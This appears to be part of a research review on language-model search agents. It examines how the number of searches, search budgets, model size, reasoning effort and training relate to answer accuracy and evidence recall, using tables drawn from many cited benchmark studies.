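Later queries also tend to be worse. Tian and colleagues estimated query quality using query performance prediction, which judges how well a query worked from its search results, without a person marking which documents are relevant. One version uses the retriever's score for its top result. The estimates generally fell from the first round to the fifth for both agents. Tian and colleagues suggest that the poor results from late queries add irrelevant text, which makes the agent's reasoning worse.

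This decline may come from a change in which questions are being averaged, rather than from an agent's queries getting worse during a run. Every question that prompted a search contributes a first query, but only those on which the agent was still searching contribute a fifth. If these questions were harder to search for from the start, the average would fall even if query quality stayed constant within each run. Tian and colleagues consider this the most likely reason for the decline. The estimates are also rough, since for first queries their correlation with the F1 of the final answer ranges from 0.01 to 0.25.

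Agents can also fail after finding useful evidence. Lee and colleagues inspected failed runs by hand and concluded that many errors arose because the agent lost track of candidates or constraints. In one run, the agent had to name a K-pop group that matched clues about a competition before its debut, its members' nationalities and its albums. The agent searched for each clue but matched the clues to different artists. It answered Winner, which did not fit the album clue. The correct answer was Ladies' Code.

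In another case, the agent had to identify a television drama before looking for a song from its soundtrack. It started from the lyrics instead, settled on the wrong drama and returned a song from that one. Lee and colleagues note that once an agent commits to a candidate, it mostly searches for confirmation. These searches add to the call count without testing whether the candidate is right.

How often this happens depends on the agent and the benchmark. For five of Liu and Zhu's six agents, between 51.6% and 64.1% of errors came from runs that never retrieved a document containing the answer. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, slightly more than half of the errors came after it had retrieved such a document.

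### How a search budget distorts the comparison

When a failed run reaches its search limit, we can't tell how many more searches it would have made. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 9.80 searches on the Korean questions it got wrong, with a limit of ten. Any run that stopped before the limit made at most nine searches, so at least 80% of the failed runs must have used all ten.

Statisticians call such data censored, meaning the true value is higher than or equal to the recorded one, by an unknown amount. The subagents in *SearchSwarm* are a clear example, with a large cluster of BrowseComp runs at their limit of 50 turns. Censoring usually makes the gap in search length between right and wrong answers look smaller, because failed runs reach the limit more often.

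A budget can also have the opposite effect by turning late successes into failures. If the limit is ten searches, an agent that would have found the answer on its fourteenth has to answer early, probably incorrectly, and the run counts as a long failure.

Lee and colleagues therefore warn that their comparison of right and wrong answers does not show that ten searches are enough. They tested this by doubling the limit for two models on a sample of 100 questions, 80 from the main set and 20 that an AI agent had generated to be difficult. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy changed from 29% to 28%, and K-EXAONE-236B-A23B's rose from 12% to 16%.

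The score changed by only one question for one model and four for the other, and either change could easily be chance. Gemma-4-31B averaged 7.4 searches on the main set, so it often stopped before the lower limit, while K-EXAONE-236B-A23B averaged 9.3 and had more to gain from a higher limit. The test rules out a very large benefit from ten more searches for these two models, but not a modest one.

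### Simpson's paradox

Agents that search more can be more accurate overall even though each of them does worse on the questions where it searches more. In this invented example, two agents each answer 100 easy and 100 hard questions:

| Agent | Calls per easy question | Easy questions right | Calls per hard question | Hard questions right | Average calls | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
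| A | 2 | 40% | 4 | 10% | 3 | 25% |
| B | 8 | 80% | 16 | 40% | 12 | 60% |

Within each agent, longer searches end in correct answers less often. Agent A's accuracy falls from 40% to 10% when it makes four calls instead of two, and agent B's falls from 80% to 40% when it makes 16 instead of eight. Even so, B, which makes four times as many calls as A, gets more than twice as many questions right.

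This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The correlation between calls and right answers is −0.35 within agent A and −0.41 within agent B, but +0.12 across all 400 runs. The combined correlation mostly reflects the difference between the agents, while the correlations within each agent reflect the difference between easy and hard questions.

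Tian and colleagues' results show a similar contrast. With each of the three retrievers, Search-R1 ran slightly more search rounds than R1-Searcher and had a much higher F1, yet both agents did worse on the questions where they searched more. The extra searching probably doesn't explain Search-R1's advantage, since the two agents differed by only 0.01 rounds per question with E5, and only Search-R1 had trained on Natural Questions.

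The Korean results show the same pattern, though less clearly. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between average searches and accuracy is about +0.34, but nine of the ten searched more when they were wrong. With so few models, the correlation could be due to chance.

Neither pattern in the invented example shows how much B's extra calls on hard questions help. Suppose B would get only 20% of the hard questions right if it had to answer after eight calls. The next eight calls would then double its accuracy to 40%, even though its long searches would still be less accurate than its short ones. If B would already get 40% right after eight calls, the next eight would not improve its accuracy. The table would be identical in both cases, so only an intervention could distinguish them.

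## What happens when the same agent is made to search more or less?

Agents usually become much more accurate when they are allowed two or three searches instead of one. Raising the limit further brings small gains on average, and some agents do worse. Many agents stop well before they reach a high limit, so requiring a set number of searches is a more direct test of how searching affects accuracy, but the experiments that do this are small.

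### The marginal value of a search

The marginal value of one more search is the expected change in accuracy minus the cost of the search. If *A*(*k*) is an agent's accuracy when it has to answer after *k* searches, this value is *A*(*k* + 1) − *A*(*k*) − *c*, where *c* is the cost of the next search divided by the value of a right answer. If a right answer is worth $1 and a search costs one cent, the search has to raise the chance of a right answer by more than one percentage point to be worth making.

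In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a team largely from Google, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp and added up the price of its tool calls and of the text it processed. With a limit of 10 searches and 10 page reads, the agent cost 5.2 cents per question and got 10.3% right, or roughly 50 cents per right answer. With both limits raised to 100, it cost 9.9 cents per question and got 12.6% right, so each additional right answer cost roughly $2. Tool calls made up only about 1.6 of the 9.9 cents. The rest paid for processing text, including the text returned by the searches.

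### Raising a low limit

McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, limited six models to one, two or three searches, or set no search limit. Each search returned five passages. The program told the model how many searches it had left and withdrew the search tool when none remained. These are the results on HotpotQA:

| Model | One search | Up to two | Up to three | No search limit |
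|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 70.17% | 86.05% | 86.70% | 92.92% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.95% | 72.02% | 80.48% | 77.94% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.38% | 74.30% | 78.16% | 80.47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.38% | 66.38% | 72.20% | 68.52% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 48.18% | 68.31% | 69.38% | 64.45% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 49.68% | 61.03% | 63.38% | 65.31% |

Averaged over the six models, allowing a second search added 15.2 percentage points, and allowing a third added another 3.7. Removing the limit then made almost no difference (−0.1 points).

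McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that accuracy rises reliably up to about three searches and then levels off, but of their three benchmarks, only HotpotQA fits that description well. Going from three searches to no limit added an average of 4.5 points on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 5.9 points on the multi-hop benchmark 2WikiMultihopQA.

The paper also states that accuracy increases with every step for all models and benchmarks, but its own figures contradict this. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 14B lost between 2.5 and 4.9 points when the limit was removed. With roughly 500 questions per benchmark, the sampling error is about ±4 points, so these losses could be due to chance.

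Extra searches also give a model more chances to reason, which could itself improve the answer, but one comparison suggests that the searches matter more. On 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-4.1-mini answered 55.8% of questions correctly when it could search freely but generate only 500 tokens, and 30.6% when it could generate 16,000 tokens but search only once.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on their 200 news questions, with limits of one, three, five and seven searches. They kept the limit on page visits at five.

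| Model | One search | Up to three | Up to five | Up to seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 48.5% | 80.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (no thinking) | 20.0% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.5% | 79.0% | 82.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.5% | 72.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.5% | 69.0% | 72.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.5% | 70.0% | 60.5% | 74.5% |
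| Qwen3 8B | 22.0% | 48.0% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.5% | 47.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.0% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 29.5% |

Average accuracy across the nine models rises from 34.7% with one search to 63.7% with three, but only to 64.6% with five and 64.7% with seven.

Part of the first jump, from one search to three, comes from fewer formatting failures. Zhang and colleagues found that open models often ignored a very low search limit and produced output in the wrong format, which counted as a failure. A higher limit gave them fewer chances to break the rule. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 7.5% with one search but 14.0% with no search tool, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 6.0% with one search and 10.0% with no tool. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1, the two highest-scoring models with one search, gained only 10.0 and 6.5 points from two more.

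All nine models tested by Zhang and colleagues scored higher when allowed up to seven searches than when allowed one. The paper calls these gains consistent, but between five and seven searches GPT-4.1 lost 6 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 15. With 200 questions, a 6-point drop could be chance, but a 15-point drop probably isn't. The two extra searches aren't an obvious cause, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 2.9 searches when allowed five. Something else may have gone wrong in the seven-search run.

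### Limits that agents don't reach

A higher limit can only matter on questions where the agent would have reached the old one. Liu and colleagues report how often that happened on BrowseComp:

| Model | Search limit | Average searches | Questions that reached the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 13.77 | 9.24% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 13.95 | 0.79% | 12.4% |
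| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 14.24 | 0.00% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 22.77 | 42.81% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 28.88 | 14.22% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 29.93 | 2.60% | 10.0% |

When the search limit rose from 30 to 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only half a search more per question, but its accuracy rose by 2.1 points. The extra searches probably don't explain the whole gain. Only 9.24% of questions had reached the limit of 30, so about 23% of those would have had to change from wrong to right to produce it. That rate is nearly twice the model's overall accuracy, and the model had already searched 30 times on each of these questions. Much of the gain is more likely due to chance, since accuracy at the limit of 100 varied by about 1.2 points between repeated runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the limit of 30 far more often and gained only one point.

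Other results also show little benefit from a generous limit. In the Korean test by Lee and colleagues, doubling the limit from 10 to 20 produced no clear gain for either model. By contrast, a limit that interrupts most runs can greatly reduce performance. When Liu and colleagues limited a coding agent to 50 tool calls per task, it used 46 on average and completed 36.8% of its tasks. With a limit of 70, it completed 63.0%.

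Liu and colleagues argue that search agents fail to use larger budgets because they don't keep track of what they have left. Their remedy, Budget Tracker, adds a note after every tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. At the start, it also gives the model brief advice on using tools at different budget levels. With a limit of 100 calls, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 14.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2% to 14.0%.

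With a limit of 10, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, while the model's searches rose only from 7.9 to 8.5 per question. Page reads nearly doubled, but from a low base of 0.6. More searching therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for the higher accuracy. The model may have chosen its calls better, perhaps because of the tracker's advice rather than its running count. The gains are also not much larger than the variation between runs.

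### Requiring a number of searches

In *AutoSearch*, Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) told models to make exactly zero, one, two, three or four searches before answering. A model may not follow the instruction, but this method comes closer to measuring *A*(*k*) than a limit on searches does, because it can also make a model search more than it otherwise would.

The best number of searches depended on the questions. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct came close to its best accuracy after one search. On Bamboogle, a set of multi-hop questions, its accuracy rose until the third search and then fell.

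The best number of searches also depended on the model. On Bamboogle, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters kept improving up to the largest number of searches tested. The 7-billion-parameter model peaked at two searches and the 14-billion-parameter model at three, and both did worse with more. Sun and colleagues infer that each combination of question and agent has a "minimal sufficient search depth". The idea is plausible, but the exact peaks are uncertain. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so each is worth 0.8 points, and the order of the peaks doesn't follow model size.

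Doug Turnbull, who writes about search engineering on his blog softwaredoug, tested a minimum number of tool calls on product search. He gave GPT-5-mini two search tools, one matching words and one matching meaning, and asked it to find and rank products from an Amazon dataset. With no minimum, it used each tool about once. He then changed the program to send the model back to work, with some encouragement, if it had made fewer than four calls, and to reject any query too similar to an earlier one.

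The average ranking score rose from 0.410 to 0.431 with the minimum and the ban on repeated queries. The score is NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant items are near the top. GPT-5 scored 0.453 without these rules. Because Turnbull introduced both rules together, the test doesn't show which of them helped. It also measures how well an agent ranks products, so the result may not carry over to answering questions.

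Liu and colleagues applied softer pressure by automatically reminding the agent of its remaining budget and prompting it to explore other sources each time it proposed an answer. This continued until the agent responded five times in a row without using a tool. Accuracy on BrowseComp rose and then leveled off, though it leveled off later when the agent also had Budget Tracker.

*InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar plateau, but the evidence is weaker. It tested agents on 621 tasks in areas such as medicine, finance and maps. GLM-4.5's accuracy generally rose with the number of tool calls up to about eight, then leveled off or fell. Du and colleagues attribute this to redundant information. But the only control on calls they describe is a fixed limit of 20, so the agent appears to have chosen how many to make. If so, the results compare tasks on which the same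 agent made more or fewer calls, and the plateau could arise because it made more calls on harder tasks.

Du and colleagues also report an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.57 across models between accuracy and a turning point, the number of calls after which a model's input text stopped growing quickly. This is different from the correlation between accuracy and the total number of calls. Their chart shows four models. If the R² comes from those four, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying correlation runs from about −0.75 to 0.99, which is too wide to tell whether the correlation is positive or negative.

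### Stopping a long search early

Liu and Zhu use completed runs on *BrowseComp-Plus* to estimate how many correct answers agents would keep if they stopped searching sooner. They count a correct answer as kept under a search limit if the agent retrieved a gold document within that limit or never retrieved one at all. By this count, the six agents would keep between 86.3% and 92.4% of their correct answers with a limit of 20 searches, and at least 97.0% with a limit of 40.

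These figures are upper bounds, because an agent may need more than its first gold document or may use later searches to confirm its answer. They still show that late searches have some value. An agent that gets 70% of questions right would lose at least five percentage points if a limit of 20 eliminated 8% of its correct answers.

Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, measured accuracy during the run instead. At every step, they copied the run and asked the agent in the copy to answer immediately, while the original continued undisturbed. This method comes closest to tracing *A*(*k*) for an agent searching normally.

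Of the seven agents tested on *BrowseComp-Plus*, four came close to their final accuracy within several steps and then continued with little benefit. A fifth did too, but tended to stop once it had the right answer. The other two, GLM-4.7 and Tongyi DeepResearch, kept improving gradually. A single early cutoff would therefore have reduced some agents' accuracy far more than others'.

Soudani and colleagues then added a controller that could let the agent continue, redirect it or make it stop. On average across the agents, it cut the number of searches by 14, and accuracy rose by 3%. Fewer searches can't fully explain that rise, because the controller also changed what the agents searched for.

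### How an extra search can lower accuracy

An extra search can lead an agent to correct a wrong answer or replace a right one with a wrong one. Suppose the agent would be right with probability *A* if it stopped now. If another search would correct a share *g* of its wrong answers and make a share *h* of its right answers wrong, accuracy changes by (1 − *A*)*g* − *Ah*.

Suppose a search corrects 10% of wrong answers (*g*) and spoils 5% of right ones (*h*). An agent that is right 30% of the time then gains 7 percentage points and loses 1.5, so the search helps. If the agent is right 80% of the time, it gains only 2 points and loses 4, so the search hurts. Accuracy can therefore peak and then decline even while every search still corrects some errors. This may partly explain why easier questions need fewer searches, although *g* and *h* will also differ between questions and agents.

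Retrieving a distracting document can spoil an answer. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which agents were asked whether Umm Al-Tuyour, Hama Governorate and Sharqliyya, which are all in Syria, are in the same country. StepSearch looked up each place separately. Its first search returned pages about Turaif, a town in Saudi Arabia, and it concluded that Umm Al-Tuyour was also in Saudi Arabia. After two more searches, it answered "Syria" to the yes-or-no question. The agent trained by Sun and colleagues searched once and correctly answered "yes". However, only one of the three places had its own page in the results, so the agent may have been partly guessing.

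*QREF* (2026) provides broader but less direct evidence from 300 runs. Agents answered correctly in 11 of the 41 runs without an ineffective batch of queries (26.8%), but in only 16 of the 259 runs with at least one (6.2%). *QREF* suggests that poor results add noise and cause further mistakes, but differences in question difficulty could account for much of the gap.

Extra results can also crowd the context, so that the model overlooks useful text. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested two models on 100 questions, each with a misleading hint, and raised the number of results per search from five to 20. Average recall of the gold documents rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5, and the agents opened a gold page no more often. This is consistent with crowding but doesn't prove it. The confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from −5 to 6 points,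 and the test varied the number of results per search, not the number of searches.

Crowding can't explain every plateau. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, accuracy leveled off even though the program deleted all but the latest tool results at each step.

Finally, an agent can abandon a correct answer, as in the *MetaRAG* case, where it identified Toby Kebbell but then moved on to Tom Hiddleston. Sun and colleagues measured how often a model could have answered correctly before its last required search. This became much more common once the number of searches passed the point of best accuracy. The measure also includes answers that stayed right, so most of those extra searches may only have been wasted, but where accuracy fell, some right answers must have become wrong.

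A related failure is finding the evidence but not using it. In another of their cases, an agent called HiPRAG had to name the region of the Argentine city of Gualeguaychú. Its first search found that the city is in Entre Ríos province, and its second returned documents placing Entre Ríos in the Mesopotamia region, but the agent answered "central region". The second search was necessary and successful, but it did not improve accuracy.

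### When more search pays

More searching helps when the agent still lacks a fact and its next query has a good chance of finding it. Whether recent searches have returned anything new is a better sign of this than the number of calls already made. Soudani and colleagues found that as runs went on, agents retrieved fewer new documents and more they had already seen, until new relevant documents stopped appearing. At that point, changing the query helps more than allowing more calls.

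The agent also has to recognize a better answer when it finds one. This may be why Turnbull saw agents improve product search but not the ranking of passages from MSMarco, a collection of web search questions. A model can often tell whether a product fits a request, but it may not be able to tell which passage answers a question correctly if it couldn't answer the question itself. However, the embedding model he used had trained on MSMarco and was already hard to beat, which could also explain the difference.

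Checking answers makes extra searches more useful. Liu and colleagues built a second system, BATS, which plans its searches and checks each proposed answer against the clues in the question. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 18.7% of BrowseComp questions correctly when it stopped at the first answer that passed the check, compared with 15.4% without the checking step.

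Starting over can be a better use of the remaining budget than continuing. When BATS used its leftover calls for new attempts and a judge model chose among the answers, its accuracy rose from 18.7% to 24.6%. A new attempt can avoid a mistaken early assumption, and the judge can still choose an earlier correct answer if the new attempt fails.

None of this helps if the question has no answer. Xie and colleagues found that access to search made models less likely to abstain when they should, so an extra search on such a question can make the response worse.

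## Do larger models search more thoroughly, and why?

Larger models usually answer more questions correctly, but the idea that they also search more thoroughly combines three claims with different levels of support. Results are mixed on whether larger models make more calls. Most results suggest that they do not need more calls, and they find more of the relevant evidence in many comparisons but not all.

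A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Any comparison of sizes is a between-agent comparison, so other differences between the models can distort the result. Comparing models from one family reduces this problem because they share most of their design and training.

### Call counts within model families

The largest gap appears in the Agentic Search Queryset, the collection of search logs that Pezzuti and colleagues released with their paper. It includes logs from two versions of Search-R1, built on Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and from AutoRefine, another agent built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table shows the average number of search calls per question, with BM25 as the retriever.

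| Agent | Parameters | HotpotQA (multi-hop) | MS MARCO (web queries) | Researchy Questions (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 3 billion | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| AutoRefine | 3 billion | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Search-R1 | 7 billion | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

The paper's text gives the larger model's increase in calls as "up to +265%", or 3.65 times as many. Its table shows a much larger gap. On HotpotQA, the larger model made 21,700 calls and the smaller one made 284, so the larger model made 76 times as many. In every other setting it made at least 30 times as many. No pair of rows gives 265%. The paper's average run lengths do not match its call totals, but they also imply a gap of more than 265% in every setting.

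Size probably explains only a small part of this gap. The smaller Search-R1 answered at least 96% of the HotpotQA questions from memory, while AutoRefine, which has the same number of parameters, searched about 26 times as often. Pezzuti and colleagues describe both Search-R1 models as trained with the same method, but the smaller one's file name includes a version number that the larger one's lacks, so they may come from different rounds of training. It is also unclear from the paper whether the larger model's extra searches helped, because it gives no accuracy or recall.

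Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, found a much smaller difference when they ran Qwen3 models on 500 HotpotQA questions with the same retriever:

| Model | Searches per question | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.72 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.84 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.02 | 60.3 |

This is the clearest evidence that larger models search more, but most of the increase comes between the two smallest models. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters added only 0.18 searches. HotpotQA questions usually need just two documents, so the larger models may have needed few further searches.

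Żywot, Chen and de Rijke (2026), in *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?*, gave Qwen3 models tools for searching, running code and keeping notes, and tested them on 165 GAIA tasks. Accuracy rose from 13.3% with 4 billion parameters to 25.5% with 32 billion. They associate the improvement with steadier and better-chosen tool use rather than more calls.

### Size against reasoning effort

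Reasoning effort can change the number of searches far more than size does. Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss on *BrowseComp-Plus* at three effort levels. These are the results with the Qwen3-Embedding-8B retriever:

| Model | Effort | Searches per question | Evidence recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | Low | 1.87 | 17.37% | 13.37% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Medium | 13.64 | 41.31% | 29.88% |
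| gpt-oss-20B | High | 23.87 | 49.29% | 34.58% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Low | 2.21 | 22.50% | 24.94% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Medium | 9.64 | 43.45% | 37.59% |
| gpt-oss-120B | High | 18.35 | 52.63% | 42.89% |

Raising effort from low to high multiplied the number of searches by 13 for the smaller model and by 8 for the larger one. The larger model searched 18% more than the smaller one at low effort, but 29% less at medium effort and 23% less at high effort. With BM25, the larger model also searched more at low effort and less at medium and high effort.

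The larger model found slightly more of the evidence at every effort level, even where it searched less. It also seems to have other advantages, perhaps using the evidence better or filling gaps from memory. At medium effort, it made fewer than half as many searches as the smaller model at high effort and retrieved less of the evidence, but answered slightly more questions correctly (37.6% against 34.6%). That lead is small enough to be due to chance, although a similar one appears with BM25.

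The program that runs a model can also affect the number of searches more than the model's size does. gpt-oss-120b averaged 32 searches in Liu and Zhu's program and 18 in Chen and colleagues' high-effort test, which used the same retriever.

The extra tool calls that models make with thinking turned on don't always improve accuracy. When Żywot and colleagues turned on thinking throughout their system, total tool calls rose at every model size. Accuracy rose for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, but fell from 13.3% to 9.1% for the smallest model and from 25.5% to 23.0% for the largest. With only 165 tasks, these changes in accuracy could be due to chance.

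One of their cases shows how the extra calls can go wrong. The task was to identify the author of a book shown in a museum photograph and name the military unit he joined in 1813. With thinking turned off, the largest model made three searches, identified Carl von Clausewitz and gave the right unit. With thinking turned on, it searched for the founder of the security company Blackwater and reached the limit of 15 calls without answering.

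### How many searches a model needs

A model needs a search if it would do worse without it, so testing whether a search is needed requires removing it. Liu, Sun and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state and estimates whether the model can answer one of its own search queries from memory. They then had the models answer the queries with the highest probe scores from memory instead of searching. Doing this for the top 10% of queries lowered Qwen3-32B's score on HotpotQA by only 0.6 points, but it lowered the scores of two search-trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B by about 15 points each.

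Smaller models therefore seem to need more searches than larger ones, even in a model family where they make fewer. This fits the results of Sun and colleagues, whose two larger models reached their best accuracy after fewer searches than their smallest model did.

More searches can also partly make up for a model's lower ability. McCleary and Ghawaly report that Qwen 3 14B reached 75.3% on HotpotQA with a planning step and no search limit. That was better than o4-mini with one search (70.2%) but well below o4-mini with two (86.1%).

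Smaller models made more calls when searching a knowledge graph, a database of facts about entities and the relations between them. *Delegate or Pay* (Terrenzi and Ayvaz, 2026) tested agents that answer questions by following links in such a graph. Qwen3.5-2B made 10.1 calls per question and got 70.0% right. Qwen3.5-9B made 4.7 calls and got 84.6% right, while the newer Qwen3.8-27B made 3.3 and got 87.1% right. Three much larger models, with 320 to 763 billion parameters, made between 3.2 and 3.7 calls and were about as accurate as Qwen3.8-27B.

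Terrenzi and Ayvaz say smaller models make extra calls because they lose their way more often. The rules for finishing may also add calls, because the program rejects any answer that does not appear in the retrieved facts. A small model therefore can't guess and stop, as it could in the HotpotQA test. In this setting, turning thinking on reduced Qwen3.5-9B's calls from 5.5 to 4.7 and raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 84.6%.

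### How much of the evidence a model finds

Liu and Zhu's results support the claim that larger models find more. With the same retriever, three models with up to about 120 billion parameters retrieved 52.0% to 64.2% of the gold documents, while three substantially larger ones retrieved 75.4% to 78.7%. The larger models did this without searching more, averaging 20 to 29 searches compared with 22 to 32 for the smaller ones.

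The result was similar on the live web, where Liu and Zhu ran four of the models on 200 BrowseComp questions. The large model GLM 5.1 made the fewest calls, about 65 per question, and had the highest accuracy, 64.0%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also large, made the most calls, 81, and got 61.5% right. The two smaller models made more calls than GLM 5.1 and fewer than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but got only 42.5% and 30.5% right.

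Finding the evidence accounts for a large part of the stronger models' lead. On 366 *BrowseComp-Plus* questions where some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not, those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. When Liu and Zhu controlled for recall, the advantage of each stronger agent over gpt-oss-120b shrank by 56% to 60%. But the models differ in training as well as size, so these results can't show how much of the better recall comes from size.

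Comparisons between models from the same company support the claim less. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) gave agents a BM25 retriever that saved up to 1,000 results per search and let them browse as many as they wanted. The table shows how much of the evidence appeared anywhere in the saved results and how much appeared in the excerpts the agents browsed.

| Model | Evidence in saved results | Evidence in browsed excerpts | Accuracy |
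|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 58.2% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 43.3% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 91.9% | 60.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 94.5% | 67.9% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 91.3% | 60.0% | 71.4% |

In every pair, the company's larger model was more accurate. But in the Claude and DeepSeek pairs, the smaller model found more of the evidence on both measures. One possible reason is that the program blocked the search tools after 210 seconds, which may have kept slower models from running some searches. The two Claude models also come from different generations.

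The Gemini models are a partial exception. On *BrowseComp-Plus*, Gemini 2.5 Flash searched more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is presumably larger. Flash retrieved more of the evidence than Pro with Qwen3-Embedding-8B but slightly less with BM25. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) tested both models on 1,608 questions about an invented future, so no model could have memorized the answers. Another language model acted as the search engine. Pro averaged 1.37 searches per question and Flash 0.90, but Pro found only 2.3% of the necessary facts, compared with 6.0% for Flash.

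Training and the program a model runs in can also matter more than its size. In *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model trained to work with a particular search program averaged 79.8% recall across five benchmarks, while the much larger GLM5.2 reached 72.0% in a simpler program. GLM5.2 scored higher than the smaller model when both used the same program, so size still seems to have helped.

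### Training for long searches

Models of the same size can differ widely in how much they search, and training is the most likely reason. In the invented-future test, MindWatcher 32B, an agent built for search, made 8.72 searches per question and found 34.9% of the necessary facts, while Qwen3-32B made 1.92 searches and found 12.3%. MindWatcher was also about twice as accurate, at 38.6% against 18.4%. When both models received all the facts up front, Qwen3-32B was more accurate, at 91.0% against 85.0%. MindWatcher's advantage therefore came from finding more of the facts, not from reasoning about them better.

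Training a model to search does not always make it search many times. Search-R1-32B averaged only 1.69 searches on *BrowseComp-Plus*. The same model can also search much less in one test than in another. Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 28 searches in Liu and Zhu's test but only 3.9 in the invented-future test.

If companies train their largest models most heavily for search, that training could make larger models search more thoroughly even if size itself has no effect. None of these studies tests this possibility. A test would require giving models of different sizes the same search training and comparing them before and after.

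### Splitting questions and noticing gaps

A model that breaks a question into parts can search for each fact separately. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* tested this approach by advising the model, in its instructions, to split questions and write simple queries. Qwen3-32B's searches rose only from 1.92 to 2.58 per question, but the share of necessary facts it found nearly doubled, from 12.3% to 24.0%, and its accuracy rose from 18.4% to 27.2%. The simulated search engine exaggerates the benefit because it was set up to return noise for any query about several things at once.

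The same advice helped Qwen3-30B-A3B much less. This model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time. Its coverage rose from 9.7% to 11.9% with the advice and to 17.0% when the instructions included more worked examples. Splitting questions clearly affects coverage. Larger models may be better at putting general advice into practice, but comparing two models isn't enough to establish that.

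To search thoroughly, a model also has to detect when it still lacks evidence. Qwen3-32B made about 1.9 searches per question, whether the question required up to five facts or at least 11. MindWatcher increased its searches from 5.8 on the first group to 12.0 on the second. Both models have 32 billion parameters, so size can't explain this difference.

Small models may miss gaps in their knowledge because they fill them with false information. Liu, Sun and colleagues examined 66 questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly but a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it got wrong. In 33 cases, the smaller model relied on false knowledge or discounted what it had retrieved. In 23, it searched too little or retrieved poor results, and 16 involved both problems.

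Another version of the training used only examples in which the larger model looked up its facts instead of recalling them. Compared with ordinary imitation, this raised the small model's searches from 1.89 to 2.47 per question and its F1 on HotpotQA from 47.9 to 57.6, close to the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's 58.2. This suggests that guessing from memory causes much of the size gap on HotpotQA. However, more searching evidently wasn't enough for the harder questions in *BrowseComp-Plus*, where the two kinds of training gave almost the same F1 (10.0 and 10.1) and the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 16.0.

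### Formatting tool calls and handling long contexts

Very small models have trouble making valid tool calls. *MemSearch-o1* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the smallest struggled to follow the search instructions. Its search method began to work well at about 3 billion parameters, while a competing method improved noticeably only above 7 billion. Liu, Sun and colleagues also saw small models describe a search in ordinary text, which the program did not recognize as a tool call.

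Among larger models, formatting errors depend more on whether the program accepts the model's call format. In Liu and Zhu's tests, five of the six agents made malformed calls at most 0.3% of the time. The exception, Tongyi DeepResearch, used a query format that the program did not accept. Formatting errors do not seem to explain why the smaller Search-R1 rarely searched. Pezzuti and colleagues' program stopped a run after a formatting error, and this model answered nearly every question.

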